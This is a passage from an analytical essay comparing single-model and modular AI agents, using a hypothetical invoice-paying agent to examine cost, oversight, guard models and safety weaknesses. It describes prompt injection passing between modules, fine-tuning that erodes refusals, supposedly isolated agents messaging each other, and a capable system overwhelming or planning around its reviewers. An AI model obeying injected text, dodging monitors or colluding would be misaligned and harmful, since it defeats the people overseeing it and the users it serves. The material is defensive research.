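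Averaged over pairings and formats, mixed pairs solved 6.1% of the tasks at least once, compared with 5.2% for uniform pairs. But they were less consistent, and their overall success rate was slightly lower, at 2.8% compared with 3.0%. The paper's conclusion that mixed pairs generally beat uniform ones therefore holds only for the share of tasks solved at least once. The table shows the success rate of each pairing, averaged over the four formats.

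| Planner | Executor: GPT-4.1 mini | Executor: Qwen2.5-VL 72B | Executor: Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2.3% | 2.1% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 2.2% | 2.7% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.4% | 1.6% | 4.1% |

The executor mattered much more than the planner. Gemini succeeded about 4% of the time as executor, whichever model wrote the plan. In HuggingGPT, a weaker controller made the whole system perform badly, but its executors each ran one specified task, whereas Zambrano and colleagues' executor read every web page and chose every click. The stronger model should make the difficult decisions, and in Zambrano and colleagues' design the executor made most of them.

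Separating the roles also made little difference. An agent in which a single model revised its plan at every step averaged a 2.9% success rate, compared with 3.0% for the uniform pairs. With rates this low, a few more successes or failures could change the ranking. All three models are also old, so the experiment is more useful as a warning about measures than as advice on which models to combine.

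Bechard and colleagues compared models working as single agents. Gemma-4 31B completed 46.1% of tasks at 4.1 cents per task, Qwen-3.6 27B completed 54.5% at 5.8 cents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 77.5% at 9 cents. Replacing the strong model entirely with a small one therefore saved a few cents per task but lowered the completion rate by more than 20 percentage points. They didn't test a strong planner with one of these small models as executor, the combination that supporters of modular agents recommend.

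### The cost of coordination

When work is divided, one agent has to describe the task, another has to read the description, and the results have to be combined. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured how many tokens teams of agents used to develop applications. As teams grew, the number of tokens per agent fell until there were about eight agents and then rose, while the team's total kept increasing.

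A simple model shows why the minimum per agent can mislead. Suppose a job takes *W* tokens of actual work, and each agent spends *c* tokens keeping up with each of the others. With *n* agents, the total and the amount per agent are

total = *W* + *c* × *n* × (*n* − 1)

per agent = *W*/*n* + *c* × (*n* − 1)

Each agent processes the least when *n* = √(*W*/*c*). If that happens at eight agents, *c* is *W*/64 and the total is about 1.9*W*, so the team costs nearly twice as much as a single agent even at its "most efficient" size. But each agent processes only about 23% of *W*, so if all eight can work at the same time, the job could finish about four times as fast.

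Whether a team is worth the extra cost depends on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team across 260 configurations and six benchmarks. Agents worked separately in independent teams, had a coordinator in centralised teams, and communicated directly in decentralised teams. Hybrid teams combined a coordinator with direct communication. The comparison used models of different strengths from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and kept tools, prompts and computation comparable. Teams did worse when their form of coordination did not suit the structure of the task. Stronger models improved average performance in all five arrangements, so a stronger model is the safer choice when nobody knows which form of coordination suits the task.

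Handovers also create new ways to fail. *MASLab* (2025) examined AgentVerse, in which a model first recruits a team by listing a set number of agents in a fixed format. With Qwen2.5-14B, formatting mistakes that left the system without a final answer accounted for 22% to 57% of its failures, depending on the benchmark. The researchers chose AgentVerse as an extreme case, and newer models handle formats better, but a single agent would not have needed the list.

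The best-known catalogue of such failures is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by Cemri and colleagues (2025). *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes its original version, in which human experts read the records of 150 tasks run on five frameworks and identified 14 kinds of failure. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes a later version with more than 1,600 annotated runs from seven frameworks. The 14 kinds fall into three groups, and *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives each group's share of the failures for a version with more than 200 runs.

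| Group | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and design | 41.8% | an agent disobeys the task's instructions |
| Misalignment between agents | 36.9% | an agent ignores another agent's input |
| Checking the result | 21.3% | an agent stops before the task is complete |

These shares don't show that dividing the work caused the failures, because a single agent can also disobey instructions or stop too early. Even the middle group is broader than its name suggests. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same categories to its own agents' runs and put 32.3% of the failures in the middle group. Only 2.7 percentage points of that involved an agent withholding information or ignoring another agent's input. The most common problem in the group, at 13.2%, was agents acting against their own reasoning. To measure the harm from dividing the work, someone would have to classify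 single agents' failures on the same tasks and compare the two sets.

### Do stronger models make the division unnecessary?

Developers built planners, critics and fixed procedures around models that could not plan well by themselves. On this view, a stronger model does the same planning internally, and the surrounding structure then adds cost and error. Bechard and colleagues suggest that this happened with Opus 4.6, which gained almost nothing from a separate planner. They also cite Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", that general methods tend to outperform hand-designed structure.

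Their other experiments are good evidence against badly designed tools, but they provide little evidence about whether strong models outgrow planning. An agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a catalogue of 83 narrow tools completed only 11.5% of the ServiceNow tasks. The same model completed 72.6% when it instead had one general tool that could send any request to the platform. But the catalogue had no tool for nearly two-thirds of the tasks, and it held back the weaker models too. Gemma-4 31B, for example, also did much better in the terminal than with the catalogue.

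Oota and colleagues' results fit the objection better. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek, the strongest model they tested, gained about 6 points with the best enforced structure compared with the agent without a plan, while the two weaker models gained 15 and 16. The trend is less clear on ALFWorld, where DeepSeek gained 48 points, about as much as the weakest model.

The main uncertainty is whether strong models still benefit from a planner on long tasks. Most of Bechard and colleagues' tasks took only a handful of requests to one platform, so they may have needed little planning from Opus. In Oota and colleagues' tests, enforced structure helped most on longer tasks, but they didn't test a model as strong as Opus. Developers give models longer tasks as the models improve, so planning that is unnecessary for today's tasks may become useful again on longer, harder ones, though later models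 may not need it.

Some structure also becomes more useful as models improve. When Bechard and colleagues added a web browser to their terminal agent, Sonnet overused it, which more than tripled the cost without improving the success rate. With Opus, the success rate rose from 78.7% to 81.4%. A stronger model can make better use of a choice between tools, so the objection applies more to instructions about how to think than to extra tools.

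Stronger models have not made single agents dependable. Opus alone completed 79.1% of the ServiceNow tasks, but it completed all ten variations for only about 41% of the task types. Checks by ordinary code are therefore still useful.

Cemri and colleagues argue that better models won't remove all the failures in their catalogue, because even an organisation of capable people can fail if its structure is bad. But if stronger models can't repair a badly organised team, that is also a reason to use one model instead of a team.

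The better reply is that planning ability was never the only reason to divide the work.

Lower cost is the most familiar reason to divide the work, but dividing it saves money only when a cheaper model takes over some of the calls. Giving both roles to Sonnet raised the cost. The possible saving is also smaller when the strong model is cheap. If Gemini completes a task for 9 cents, a modular agent can save at most 9 cents.

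**Privacy** is a reason to divide the work only when the best model an organisation can run itself is not good enough at planning. A bank that has to keep personal data on its own computers could send an outside planner only the facts needed for planning. But if a large open model on those computers could plan well enough, the bank could use it for everything.

Keeping information separate creates its own problems. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that Cemri and colleagues studied teams with a shared workspace. When each agent has private information instead, some failures disappear, such as losing the shared conversation, but others get worse, including failing to ask for clarification and distorting a task's scope when passing it on. New failures also appear, such as never discovering that another agent has the ability the task requires.

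**Parallel work** can save time even if every agent is a copy of the same strong model. A single agent has to read 400 contracts in sequence or in batches, and its context fills up as it reads. Twenty copies could each read 20 contracts and return a short summary. This is a reason to use several agents, but using a different model makes sense only if a cheaper one can read the contracts well enough.

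### Which tasks suit which design?

A single strong model suits short tasks and tasks where each step depends on what the last one found. If a customer asks the wholesaler why a delivery is late, the agent may start with the order, which leads it to the stock records and then to a message from the carrier. If several agents split this work, one might fail to pass on the detail that explains the delay.

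A separate planning stage is more promising when a task creates several linked records and an early mistake would spoil the later ones, such as setting up a new customer with a price list, a credit limit and a first order. Bechard and colleagues' results on ERPNext suggest that the planner should investigate how the records work before it writes the plan, and Oota and colleagues' results suggest that code should then enforce the plan.

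Trying several complete plans makes sense when the agent can start each one from a clean copy and there is a way to judge the results. The wholesaler could repair the program that imports its orders this way, since every attempt can run on test data. It should not place orders with suppliers this way, because each attempt would buy the goods again.

Parallel agents suit work that splits into independent pieces, as long as each piece is large enough to justify explaining it to an agent. They can check hundreds of supplier contracts for one clause, for example. They are usually a poor fit for writing a single contract, because every section depends on terms agreed in the others.

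Small specialised models suit steps that recur often, need little context and produce results that code can check, such as the wholesaler's order extraction. A developer who starts with a single strong model can find these steps in its logs instead of guessing them in advance.

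## Is a modular agent easier to oversee?

Cost is the best-known argument for building an agent from several models, but some AI safety researchers prefer the design for a different reason. An agent that runs on a single model leaves a record of its tool calls, while everything between those calls happens inside one network, where people can follow very little of it. Modules have to pass each other data, which gives people more places to look and to intervene. The case for modular oversight consists of four claims:

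- People can read what passes between modules.
- A developer can test each module alone.
- Each module can receive only the information and permissions it needs.
- No single module holds both a goal and the means to achieve it.

Any of these can be true while the others are false, and none of them requires the modules to be small.

### Who makes the case

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that nobody needs to build one general agent with its own goals. Developers could instead combine many AI services that each do a bounded task, including developing new services, an approach he calls comprehensive AI services. The components might be as opaque as any neural network, but developers could choose what information each one receives and monitor what it passes on.

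Drexler later applied the idea to planning in his "open agency" model. People supply a goal as a prompt, and generative models propose several plans. Other models criticise the plans and help people choose one, and separate agents carry it out in small steps, with a budget and a schedule. He opposes a design in which a single agent takes the actions without revealing its goals and plans.

The research organisation Ought wants people to supervise how a system works, not just its results. The company Conjecture has a related programme, and its *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) gives the aim as "predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs". An AGI here is an AI that can do any task people routinely do. Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* promises systems that explain their work in readable language, so users can edit the method and correct mistakes.

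After AutoGPT appeared in 2023, several writers made similar arguments about ordinary agents. AutoGPT's goals, plans and stored memories were in English, so a person could in principle pause it, edit the text and let it continue. The same writers also warned that a capable agent would produce far more text than anyone could read, and that the text might not match what happened inside the model.

### An agent that pays invoices

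Suppose the wholesaler has an agent that pays its suppliers. A small model, the extractor, copies the important fields from each invoice. Ordinary code compares them with the purchase order, the delivery record and the supplier's details on file. A large model, the planner, then proposes to pay the invoice, hold it or query it, and writes a short reason. A payment gateway, also ordinary code, sends any payment to the bank.

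| Boundary | What passes | What a reviewer can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractor to matching code | supplier, invoice number, amount, bank account | whether the fields agree with the invoice | anything that has no field, such as a handwritten note |
| Matching code to planner | the fields and a list of mismatches | whether the mismatches are real | problems for which nobody wrote a rule |
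| Planner to gateway | account, amount, date, reason | whether the payment fits the order | what led the model to its decision |
| Gateway to bank | the payment instruction | whether it equals the approved payment | whether the wholesaler owed the money |

Nowaczyk recommends giving every message a fixed structure and labelling it as a proposal, a critique or a decision. The gateway can then ignore anything that isn't a decision, so a suggestion from the planner can't reach the bank by accident.

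### What can people learn from the messages?

People can learn what the agent is about to do. As Drexler points out, later components must be able to interpret a plan as actions, so the plan can't remain a pattern of numbers inside a model. For example, the planner's proposal must contain an account and an amount, or the gateway has nothing to send. Drexler says only "with caveats" that people can interpret plans too, but he adds that a poorly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection.

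It is harder to learn why the planner chose an action. The reason it gives is more output from the same model, and need not match the computation behind the decision. The planner might approve an invoice because the supplier's name is familiar, but write that it did so because the amount matches the order. If the amount does match, a reviewer will find nothing wrong. The fault shows only when the planner approves a familiar supplier's invoice for the wrong amount.

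HuggingGPT's invented confidence figure for the tiger was a similar problem, but people could spot it because the system recorded each specialist's output separately. If a single model had processed the picture and produced the same figure, there would have been no separate outputs to compare it with.

A readable plan is also useful only if the agent follows it. Oota and colleagues found that agents often depart from plans when no code enforces them. The invoice agent avoids this at the last step because the gateway can refuse any payment that differs from the approved proposal.

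Short, structured messages are easy to check but lose information. If a supplier has written "credit note to follow" in the margin and the extractor has no field for it, the note won't reach the planner. A free-text field would solve this, but it would make the messages harder to check and let the extractor pass on any text. It is probably better to keep the fields narrow and attach the original invoice for the person who approves the payment.

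Drexler suggests that developers can learn more than the messages contain by training a second model to look for a particular kind of information in a component's internal numbers. If the second model can work out the supplier's country from the planner's numbers, for example, the planner had that information available, although it may not have used it. Drexler limits this method to components that aren't actively hiding things. The method also requires access to the component's internals, which a company has for an open model on its own computers but not for one it rents. Local specialists are therefore easier to inspect than a hosted planner, although the planner's reasoning usually matters more.

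### Testing modules alone

Drexler argues that developers can test a component more cleanly when it isn't part of a larger agent, which might have goals of its own and a reason to deceive the testers. They can also reuse a component that has passed its tests, and compare competing versions of it. This works well for the extractor, which the wholesaler can test on a thousand invoices with known answers, much as it tested its order specialist.

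Testing each module separately can miss faults that appear only when certain conditions occur together. If each of the four modules can meet 20 kinds of situation, testing them one at a time takes 80 cases, testing every pair takes 2,400, and testing every combination takes 160,000. Clear boundaries between modules make this more manageable. For instance, a crooked scan can affect the matching code only through the fields that the extractor passes on, so the developer can test that code with wrong fields and doesn't need a collection of bad scans.

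Testing a module alone also relies on the module doing the job its name suggests. Ought (2022) warns that it may not, using MuZero as an example. MuZero, a program that learned to play Go, chess and shogi at expert level, has three networks. One turns the board into an internal state, another predicts the next state after a move, and a third estimates the value of a state and suggests moves. Training adjusts all three together to get good results, so the "states" need not correspond to anything a person would recognise, even though the second network looks like a model of the world that people could examine separately.

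### Supervising process instead of outcomes

Ought's remedy is process supervision, in which people divide a task into steps that make sense separately and judge whether each step is done properly. Outcome supervision instead adjusts a system according to how good its final results are. Ought compares process supervision to the engineering of the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers had not watched many similar telescopes succeed, but they expected this one to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan.

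Process supervision can be used when results arrive too late or not at all, as with a forecast for 30 years from now. It also gives a system no final score to exploit. Suppose the wholesaler trained its planner to pay on time and receive few complaints from suppliers. Suppliers complain about late payments but rarely about overpayments, so the planner might learn to pay doubtful invoices. Under process supervision, the wholesaler would instead train it to compare each invoice with the delivery record before proposing a payment.

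This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because a model can learn to produce steps that merely look right to the person judging them. People's limited time might also be better spent describing the desired result more carefully. For invoices, process supervision makes sense because accountants already have a written procedure. It is much less useful when nobody knows the right steps, such as when designing an advertising campaign.

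Ought expects strong pressure to train systems on outcomes, since training all the components together almost always improves any single measure of performance. Developers may start by dividing the task sensibly, but after enough joint training nobody can interpret each component on its own. End-to-end systems have already replaced structured ones in vision and language for this reason.

The agents described earlier differ in how exposed they are to this pressure. α-UMi's three models each learn from their own part of the work, while Orchestrator-8B's reward depends on how the whole task went. The models Orchestrator-8B calls don't change during this training, so they keep their separate jobs. But the reward doesn't favour requests that a person could easily follow.

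In reply, Ought describes a system in which one component would propose changes and another would reject any that blurred the components' roles. Ought admits that this depends on a fairly clear distinction between components that have their own role and those that don't. It also thinks a little outcome training would be acceptable if most of the system remained process-based.

### Limiting information and permissions

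Drexler points out that a component can't pass on information it doesn't have, however it encodes its messages. For example, the extractor can't reveal the wholesaler's payment history without having received it. Withholding information from a component is a stronger safeguard than reading its messages, because it works even when nobody understands them.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to permissions. Each agent registers a role, such as "data analyst", which determines the tools it can call and the tables it can read. Nowaczyk proposes making access read-only by default and allowing only narrow, reversible actions.

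In the invoice agent, the extractor receives one invoice at a time and has no internet access. The planner can look up orders but can't contact the bank, and the gateway can pay only accounts in the supplier file. Whatever goes wrong in the extractor, the worst it can do is pass on wrong fields.

A single-model agent can have a strict gateway too, but it can't easily separate reading outside documents from proposing payments, because the same model does both with the same history. This matters because an invoice can contain hidden instructions to the model, an attack called prompt injection.

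Drexler also argued that a component would reliably lack skills far from its task, as a vision system would lack the ability to prove theorems. This is a reasonable assumption for a network trained only on one task, but less so for today's specialised models, which usually begin as general language models. A model fine-tuned to read invoices may still be able to write a convincing email, so the developer should make sure that it can't send one.

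Withholding information also has a disadvantage, because a planner that can't see the supplier file won't detect that a bank account changed yesterday. One compromise is to let it submit a narrow query, such as whether the account has changed in the past 90 days, and have code return yes or no.

### Separating the goal from the means

The planner has the goal of settling the wholesaler's bills but can't move money itself, while the gateway that can move it has no goal. Nowaczyk suggests a similar rule for teams of agents, under which only the executor may call tools that change something, and only after a verifier approves. For actions with serious consequences, he recommends requiring two parties to agree.

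This separation means little unless something between the planner and the bank can block a payment. If the gateway sends every payment that has the right format, the planner controls the bank account in practice. Some modular designs don't have this separation. An orchestrator that chooses every step and can call every tool has both the goal and the means to pursue it, even if specialists do most of the work.

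Drexler stresses that his framework divides roles rather than ability, so a large, very capable model could fill any or all of them. The safety benefit comes from how the developer arranges permissions and checks. The only added benefit of replacing the planner with a smaller model is that a weaker planner might be less able to get around the checks.

The choice of model does matter for the verifier. Drexler thinks that diverse, independent systems are essential for checking each other and preventing collusion. Tomašev and colleagues point out that agents may be copies of one base model, which could make them less likely to work at cross purposes. But a verifier that is a copy of the same model as the planner would probably miss the same things. Even models from different companies share many errors, so ordinary code should do as much of the checking as it can.

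### Can safe modules make an unsafe agent?

Suppose the wholesaler adds a module that keeps supplier details up to date. A fraudster posing as a supplier emails new bank details and an invoice for a delivery that really took place. The new module updates the supplier file, as designed. The extractor copies the invoice correctly, and the matching code confirms that the account agrees with the file. Because the order, delivery and account all match, the planner proposes payment, and the gateway pays an account that is on its list.

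The money went to a thief even though every module did its job. The check on the bank account was worthless because the email that contained the invoice had also changed the file used for the check. A reviewer can't see this at any single boundary between modules, and needs a record of the whole run to trace the account number back to the email.

Nowaczyk says such a record should contain the plans, the arguments and results of each tool call, the reasons given for decisions, and the versions of the tools and rules in force. With this, someone can replay the run and find where it went wrong. He also wants every stored item to carry its source and the time it was saved. That would expose the fraud even if the invoice arrived in a separate run, a week after the change of account.

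Tomašev and colleagues argue more generally that interacting agents can cause harm that nobody could predict from their individual properties, for example by colluding or failing to coordinate. It can also be hard to hold anyone accountable, which they call the "problem of many hands". After the fraud, each module's builders could show that it worked as specified. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) likewise describes a gap between verifying that each agent is safe and assuring that the whole system is safe.

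Both papers are mainly about much larger systems than the invoice agent. Tomašev and colleagues worry that general intelligence might first appear in a network of many narrower agents, and they say their framework is for future networks of this kind. Their argument is theoretical, but it doesn't depend on the size of the network, since four or five modules are enough to produce the fraud.

Boundaries between modules can also fail. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that supposedly isolated agents at OpenAI had exchanged messages, though these agents were not small specialists. Developers should therefore test whether modules can communicate outside the approved channels instead of relying on the system diagram.

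Stopping a modular agent is more complicated too. Tomašev and colleagues note that overseers have to track every subtask an agent has handed to others. If the wholesaler stops only the planner, payments already in the gateway's queue will still go out.

Drexler, who supports modular systems, warned that AI services might together behave like an agent nobody intended, and called for more research on how to prevent this. But he considers this problem easier to deal with than a single, self-modifying agent that might resist control. He also suggests monitoring which services a task uses. A system that organises food production would normally use services for cooking and delivery, so a request for help with synthesising a nerve poison should trigger a warning, even if nobody can interpret the system's internal workings.

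Tomašev and colleagues also suggest that multi-agent systems may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because people can regulate visible transactions between agents instead of trying to align a hidden thought process. For example, software could slow or stop the agents when the number of transactions suddenly rises, and force requests between certain groups of agents through a monitored gateway.

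This reply is convincing when one organisation controls all the boundaries. The wholesaler can record every message in its invoice agent and test complete runs, including attempted frauds. The reply is less convincing for an open market where thousands of agents have different owners, because it may be that nobody has the whole record.

### Where does approval belong?

A person should approve a payment after the planner has specified it completely and before the gateway sends it. Approving a plan to "pay this week's invoices" is too early, because the plan doesn't specify which accounts will be paid or how much. The approval should cover the exact account, amount and invoice number, and become invalid if any of them changes.

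The gateway must also ensure that each approval leads to only one payment. If the connection to the bank fails after the gateway has sent a payment, the gateway may try again and pay twice. Nowaczyk recommends attaching a unique code to each request so the receiving system can recognise and ignore repeats.

Changes to a supplier's bank details need their own approval, since every later check relies on those details. An employee could phone the supplier on the number that was on file before the email arrived. This would have stopped the fraud at the only step where something unusual happened.

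People can't review everything carefully. If the wholesaler receives 500 invoices a day and each takes two minutes to review, reviewing them all takes almost 17 hours. Tomašev and colleagues warn that too many requests could make human verification infeasible, and that a highly capable system might deliberately overwhelm or manipulate the reviewers. The wholesaler might therefore review only payments that are over $5,000, go to a new account or have a mismatch. If those make up 8% of invoices, reviewing them takes 80 minutes a day.

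However, a $9,800 charge split into two $4,900 invoices would stay under the threshold and go through without review, so the gateway should add up recent payments to the same supplier. Tomašev and colleagues also recommend hiding the details of oversight from the agents, so that the agents can't plan around it. The planner doesn't need the threshold but might infer it if its history shows which payments went to a person.

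### Guard models

A guard model is a small classifier that checks an agent's inputs, outputs or actions for signs of harm or attack. In the invoice agent, it could score each proposed payment for signs of fraud and send the suspicious ones to an employee. It is most useful for signs that are hard to write as a rule, such as wording that resembles earlier scams. Ordinary code enforces simple rules, such as a spending limit, more reliably and with less computation.

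Two figures describe how well a guard works. The detection rate, *d*, is the share of harmful cases it flags, and the false-alarm rate, *f*, is the share of harmless cases it flags. Neither means much without the other, since a guard that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%. If a share *b* of all cases is harmful, the share of alarms that are real is

*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Suppose that one invoice in 1,000 is fraudulent. The table shows what three imaginary guards would do with 10,000 invoices, 10 of them fraudulent.

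| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Frauds caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 9 | 200 | 4% |
| 100% | 2% | 10 | 200 | 5% |
| 90% | 0.2% | 9 | 20 | 31% |

When harm is rare, most alarms are false even if the guard sounds accurate. The first guard produces about 22 false alarms for every fraud it catches, so an employee may begin to approve flagged invoices without checking them. Catching every fraud would hardly change that ratio, but a lower false-alarm rate would reduce it a great deal. The wholesaler could also have a larger model check the roughly 209 flagged invoices before a person does, which costs far less than having it check all 10,000.

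Placing a guard at every boundary increases the number of false alarms. Four guards, each with a 2% false-alarm rate, would together flag up to 8% of legitimate invoices at least once. One guard in front of the gateway is probably better, perhaps with another for incoming email.

Small models can also lean heavily towards one kind of error, as two did in opposite directions in the Wactorz benchmark. They weren't guards, but a guard makes a similar decision, so the wholesaler should measure both error rates on its own invoices. It should also test cases that span several messages, because a guard that checks one payment at a time can't detect a bill split in two.

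### Does easy assembly spread capable agents?

Better oversight of each agent might not make the world safer if modular design also leads to many more agents. A single programmer can build an agent from existing models with far less work than it takes to train a large model. Many of those agents could become more capable at once when a better model comes out. Tomašev and colleagues describe a similar possibility, in which a smarter orchestrator suddenly makes a whole network of agents more capable. They add that adoption could outpace safety measures if common standards make agents very easy to connect.

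Drexler accepts part of this objection. He agrees that AI services would make it easier to build the general agents he considers risky, and that they could help people who want to do harm, but he expects the services to help with detection and defence too. An agent made of small local models is a particular problem because no outside company can see what it is doing or withdraw its access.

Conjecture tried to limit the spread of its ideas by publishing few technical details. *A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal* (CoEm is short for cognitive emulation) objects that outsiders would then have to trust that the system is safe, much as they do with existing models. Even without a leak, news that the design worked could lead others to copy it without the same caution. Publishing the details would let outsiders check the safety claims but would also make copying easier.

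Supporters reply that companies will build agents from language models anyway, because they are useful, and that it is better to develop safety features that are cheap to add. This works only if whoever runs the agent finds the features worth paying for. Tomašev and colleagues point out that rigorous checks take time and computing power, so safer agents may lose business to agents with weaker checks. They propose safety certificates that would let safer agents charge more, but acknowledge that the costs and risks of complex tasks are hard to estimate in advance.

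The invoice agent is an easy case because the wholesaler loses its own money if the checks fail, so it has a reason to pay for them. When an agent's mistakes mostly harm other people, its owner has much less reason to pay for checks unless the law or customers demand them.

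## What new safety weaknesses does modularity create?

Dividing an agent into modules gives people more places to check it, but it also creates new ways for the agent to become unsafe. The wholesaler's specialists, for example, may refuse fewer harmful requests than the general models they started as, even if all their training examples were harmless.

### Harmless training can weaken refusals

Developers usually train general models to refuse harmful requests, but later fine-tuning can undo some of this training. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five models on ordinary examples of using websites or writing code. The table shows each model's results before and after fine-tuning.

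| Model | Type of task | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | web | 2.4% → 22.4% | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.8% → 7.9% |
| GLM-4 9B | web | 5.5% → 17.0% | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | web | 3.0% → 7.3% | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | code | 41.1% → 70.2% | 30.1% → 42.0% | 40.1% → 37.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | code | 50.8% → 83.9% | 50.2% → 77.8% | 19.9% → 3.2% |

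All five models completed more of the harmful tasks after fine-tuning. The three open models, Llama, GLM and Qwen, also completed more of the harmful code tasks after fine-tuning on code, and each refused less than 4% of those tasks.

Part of the increase comes from greater skill, because a model that can't navigate a website fails at harmful tasks too. After fine-tuning, Qwen refused 8 of the 63 harmful web tasks, up from 2, but it also completed four times as many as before. A developer who measured only refusals would have concluded that Qwen had become safer. Gemini lost most of its refusals, but this explains at most about three-fifths of the rise in harmful tasks it completed. The figures for Llama are uncertain, because another table in the paper gives the fine-tuned model 76.2% and no refusals on the web tasks.

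The first few words of a reply largely determine whether a model refuses. Before fine-tuning, all of Llama's refusals on the web tasks began with "I cannot". Afterwards, it was much more likely to begin its replies with an action. When Hahm and colleagues forced every reply to begin with "I can't", Llama refused all the harmful web tasks but completed only 10.3% of the ordinary ones, down from 22.4%.

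The proposed fix, Prefix Injection Guard (PING), searches for a better opening for the agent's replies. A language model suggests five openings in each of 20 rounds, and software scores them on how many ordinary tasks the agent completes and how many harmful ones it refuses. The developer then puts the best opening at the start of every reply. On average, PING raised refusals by 68.3 percentage points on web tasks and 44.6 on code tasks, while success on ordinary tasks fell by 1.8 points. PING was less effective for Llama on code, where the model refused only 35.6% of harmful tasks with PING alone and 39.1% when a guard model was added.

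Shorter training may also help. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that models learned a narrow task before they developed harmful behaviour, so a developer could stop training after the first and before the second. For GPT-4o, a much lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the harmful behaviour and kept 97.7% of task performance. However, those models were learning to write insecure code, so the result may not apply to training on harmless data.

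Fine-tuning can also make a model safer. In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025), fine-tuning Llama-3.1 8B reduced the success rate of prompt injections from 4.2% to 0.9% on the easiest tasks of one benchmark, and the model completed more of its ordinary tasks. The effect of fine-tuning on safety evidently depends on the training data.

Removing bad examples from that data may not prevent misbehaviour. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes models trained on synthetic records of agents prompted to act harmfully. Deleting the harmful actions from the records did not remove the resulting misbehaviour. When the prompts did not ask for harmful actions, the amount of misbehaviour depended on which model had generated the records. The large model that wrote the wholesaler's training examples may therefore also affect how much the model trained on them misbehaves.

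The risk from a specialist losing its refusals depends on what it can do. The order specialist can only return four fields, so losing its refusals changes little. A specialist that writes code or operates a browser, like the ones Hahm and colleagues tested, can do serious damage.

### Are small models less safe to begin with?

In Hahm and colleagues' study, the three open models, which had 7 to 9 billion parameters, refused between 6% and 15% of harmful code tasks before any fine-tuning. Gemini 2.0 Flash refused 20% and GPT-4o-mini 40%. These results don't show that size caused the difference, because Google and OpenAI haven't published the sizes of their models, and GPT-4o-mini was OpenAI's smaller, cheaper option. The developers' safety training may matter more.

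*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) compared how well models resist prompt injection, or hidden instructions in what they read, by running 949 attacks on each model.

| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 24.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 36.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 1.5% |
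| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 0.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the cheapest model, was harder to attack than Gemini 2.5 Pro, probably because it often failed at tasks with several steps, including those the attacker wanted it to carry out. A small model that is safe for this reason becomes less safe as it becomes more skilled. The two newest models completed most of their tasks and still resisted nearly all the attacks, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's score doesn't prove that it is immune, since attackers who adapt to their target have had some success against every leading model tested.

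### When one module obeys text from another

Prompt injection works because a model receives its instructions and the material it is processing as one stream of text. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, writes that nobody knows a reliable way to make a model follow the first and only process the second. In a modular agent, the problem can spread from one module to another. If one module summarises a supplier's email for the planner, an instruction hidden in the email may reach the planner as part of an ordinary internal message.

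*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes as a general rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action. A fixed plan like HuggingGPT's partly achieves this. If the plan is to read today's calendar and email it to the user's boss, hidden text in the calendar can't add another email, but it can still change the content of the planned one.

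Another approach is to restrict what a reading module can return. Suppose the wholesaler wants to collect this month's invoices from a folder. A separate model call can read each file and return only "yes" or "no". A malicious file can then make the model misclassify it as an invoice, but it can't affect how the agent treats the other files.

#### Separating the planner from the reader

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed a more general division between a planner and a reader. The planner receives the user's request and can use tools, but never receives untrusted text. The reader processes untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary code stores the reader's output under a name such as `$email-summary-1`, which the planner can refer to without receiving the contents.

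If the planner uses the reader to find Bob's email address in meeting notes, text hidden in the notes can still make the reader return an attacker's address instead. The planner will then send Bob's document to the attacker, even though its plan has not changed.

CaMeL, a system Google DeepMind published in 2025, closes this gap by tracking where each piece of data came from. Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a meeting reminder.

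1. The planner writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, using only the request. The program fetches the email, asks the reader for Bob's address and sends the reminder.
2. Ordinary code runs the program and tags the email as untrusted.
3. The reader returns an address. The code checks that it has the format of an email address and gives it the same tag, because it came from the email.
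4. Before sending anything, the code applies a policy. It sends the reminder if the address is one the user already trusts, and otherwise asks the user.

This design suits small models. The planner has to be capable, but Willison points out that the reader can be far less powerful and run on the user's own device. The company that hosts the planner then never receives the contents of the user's emails.

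#### What CaMeL costs

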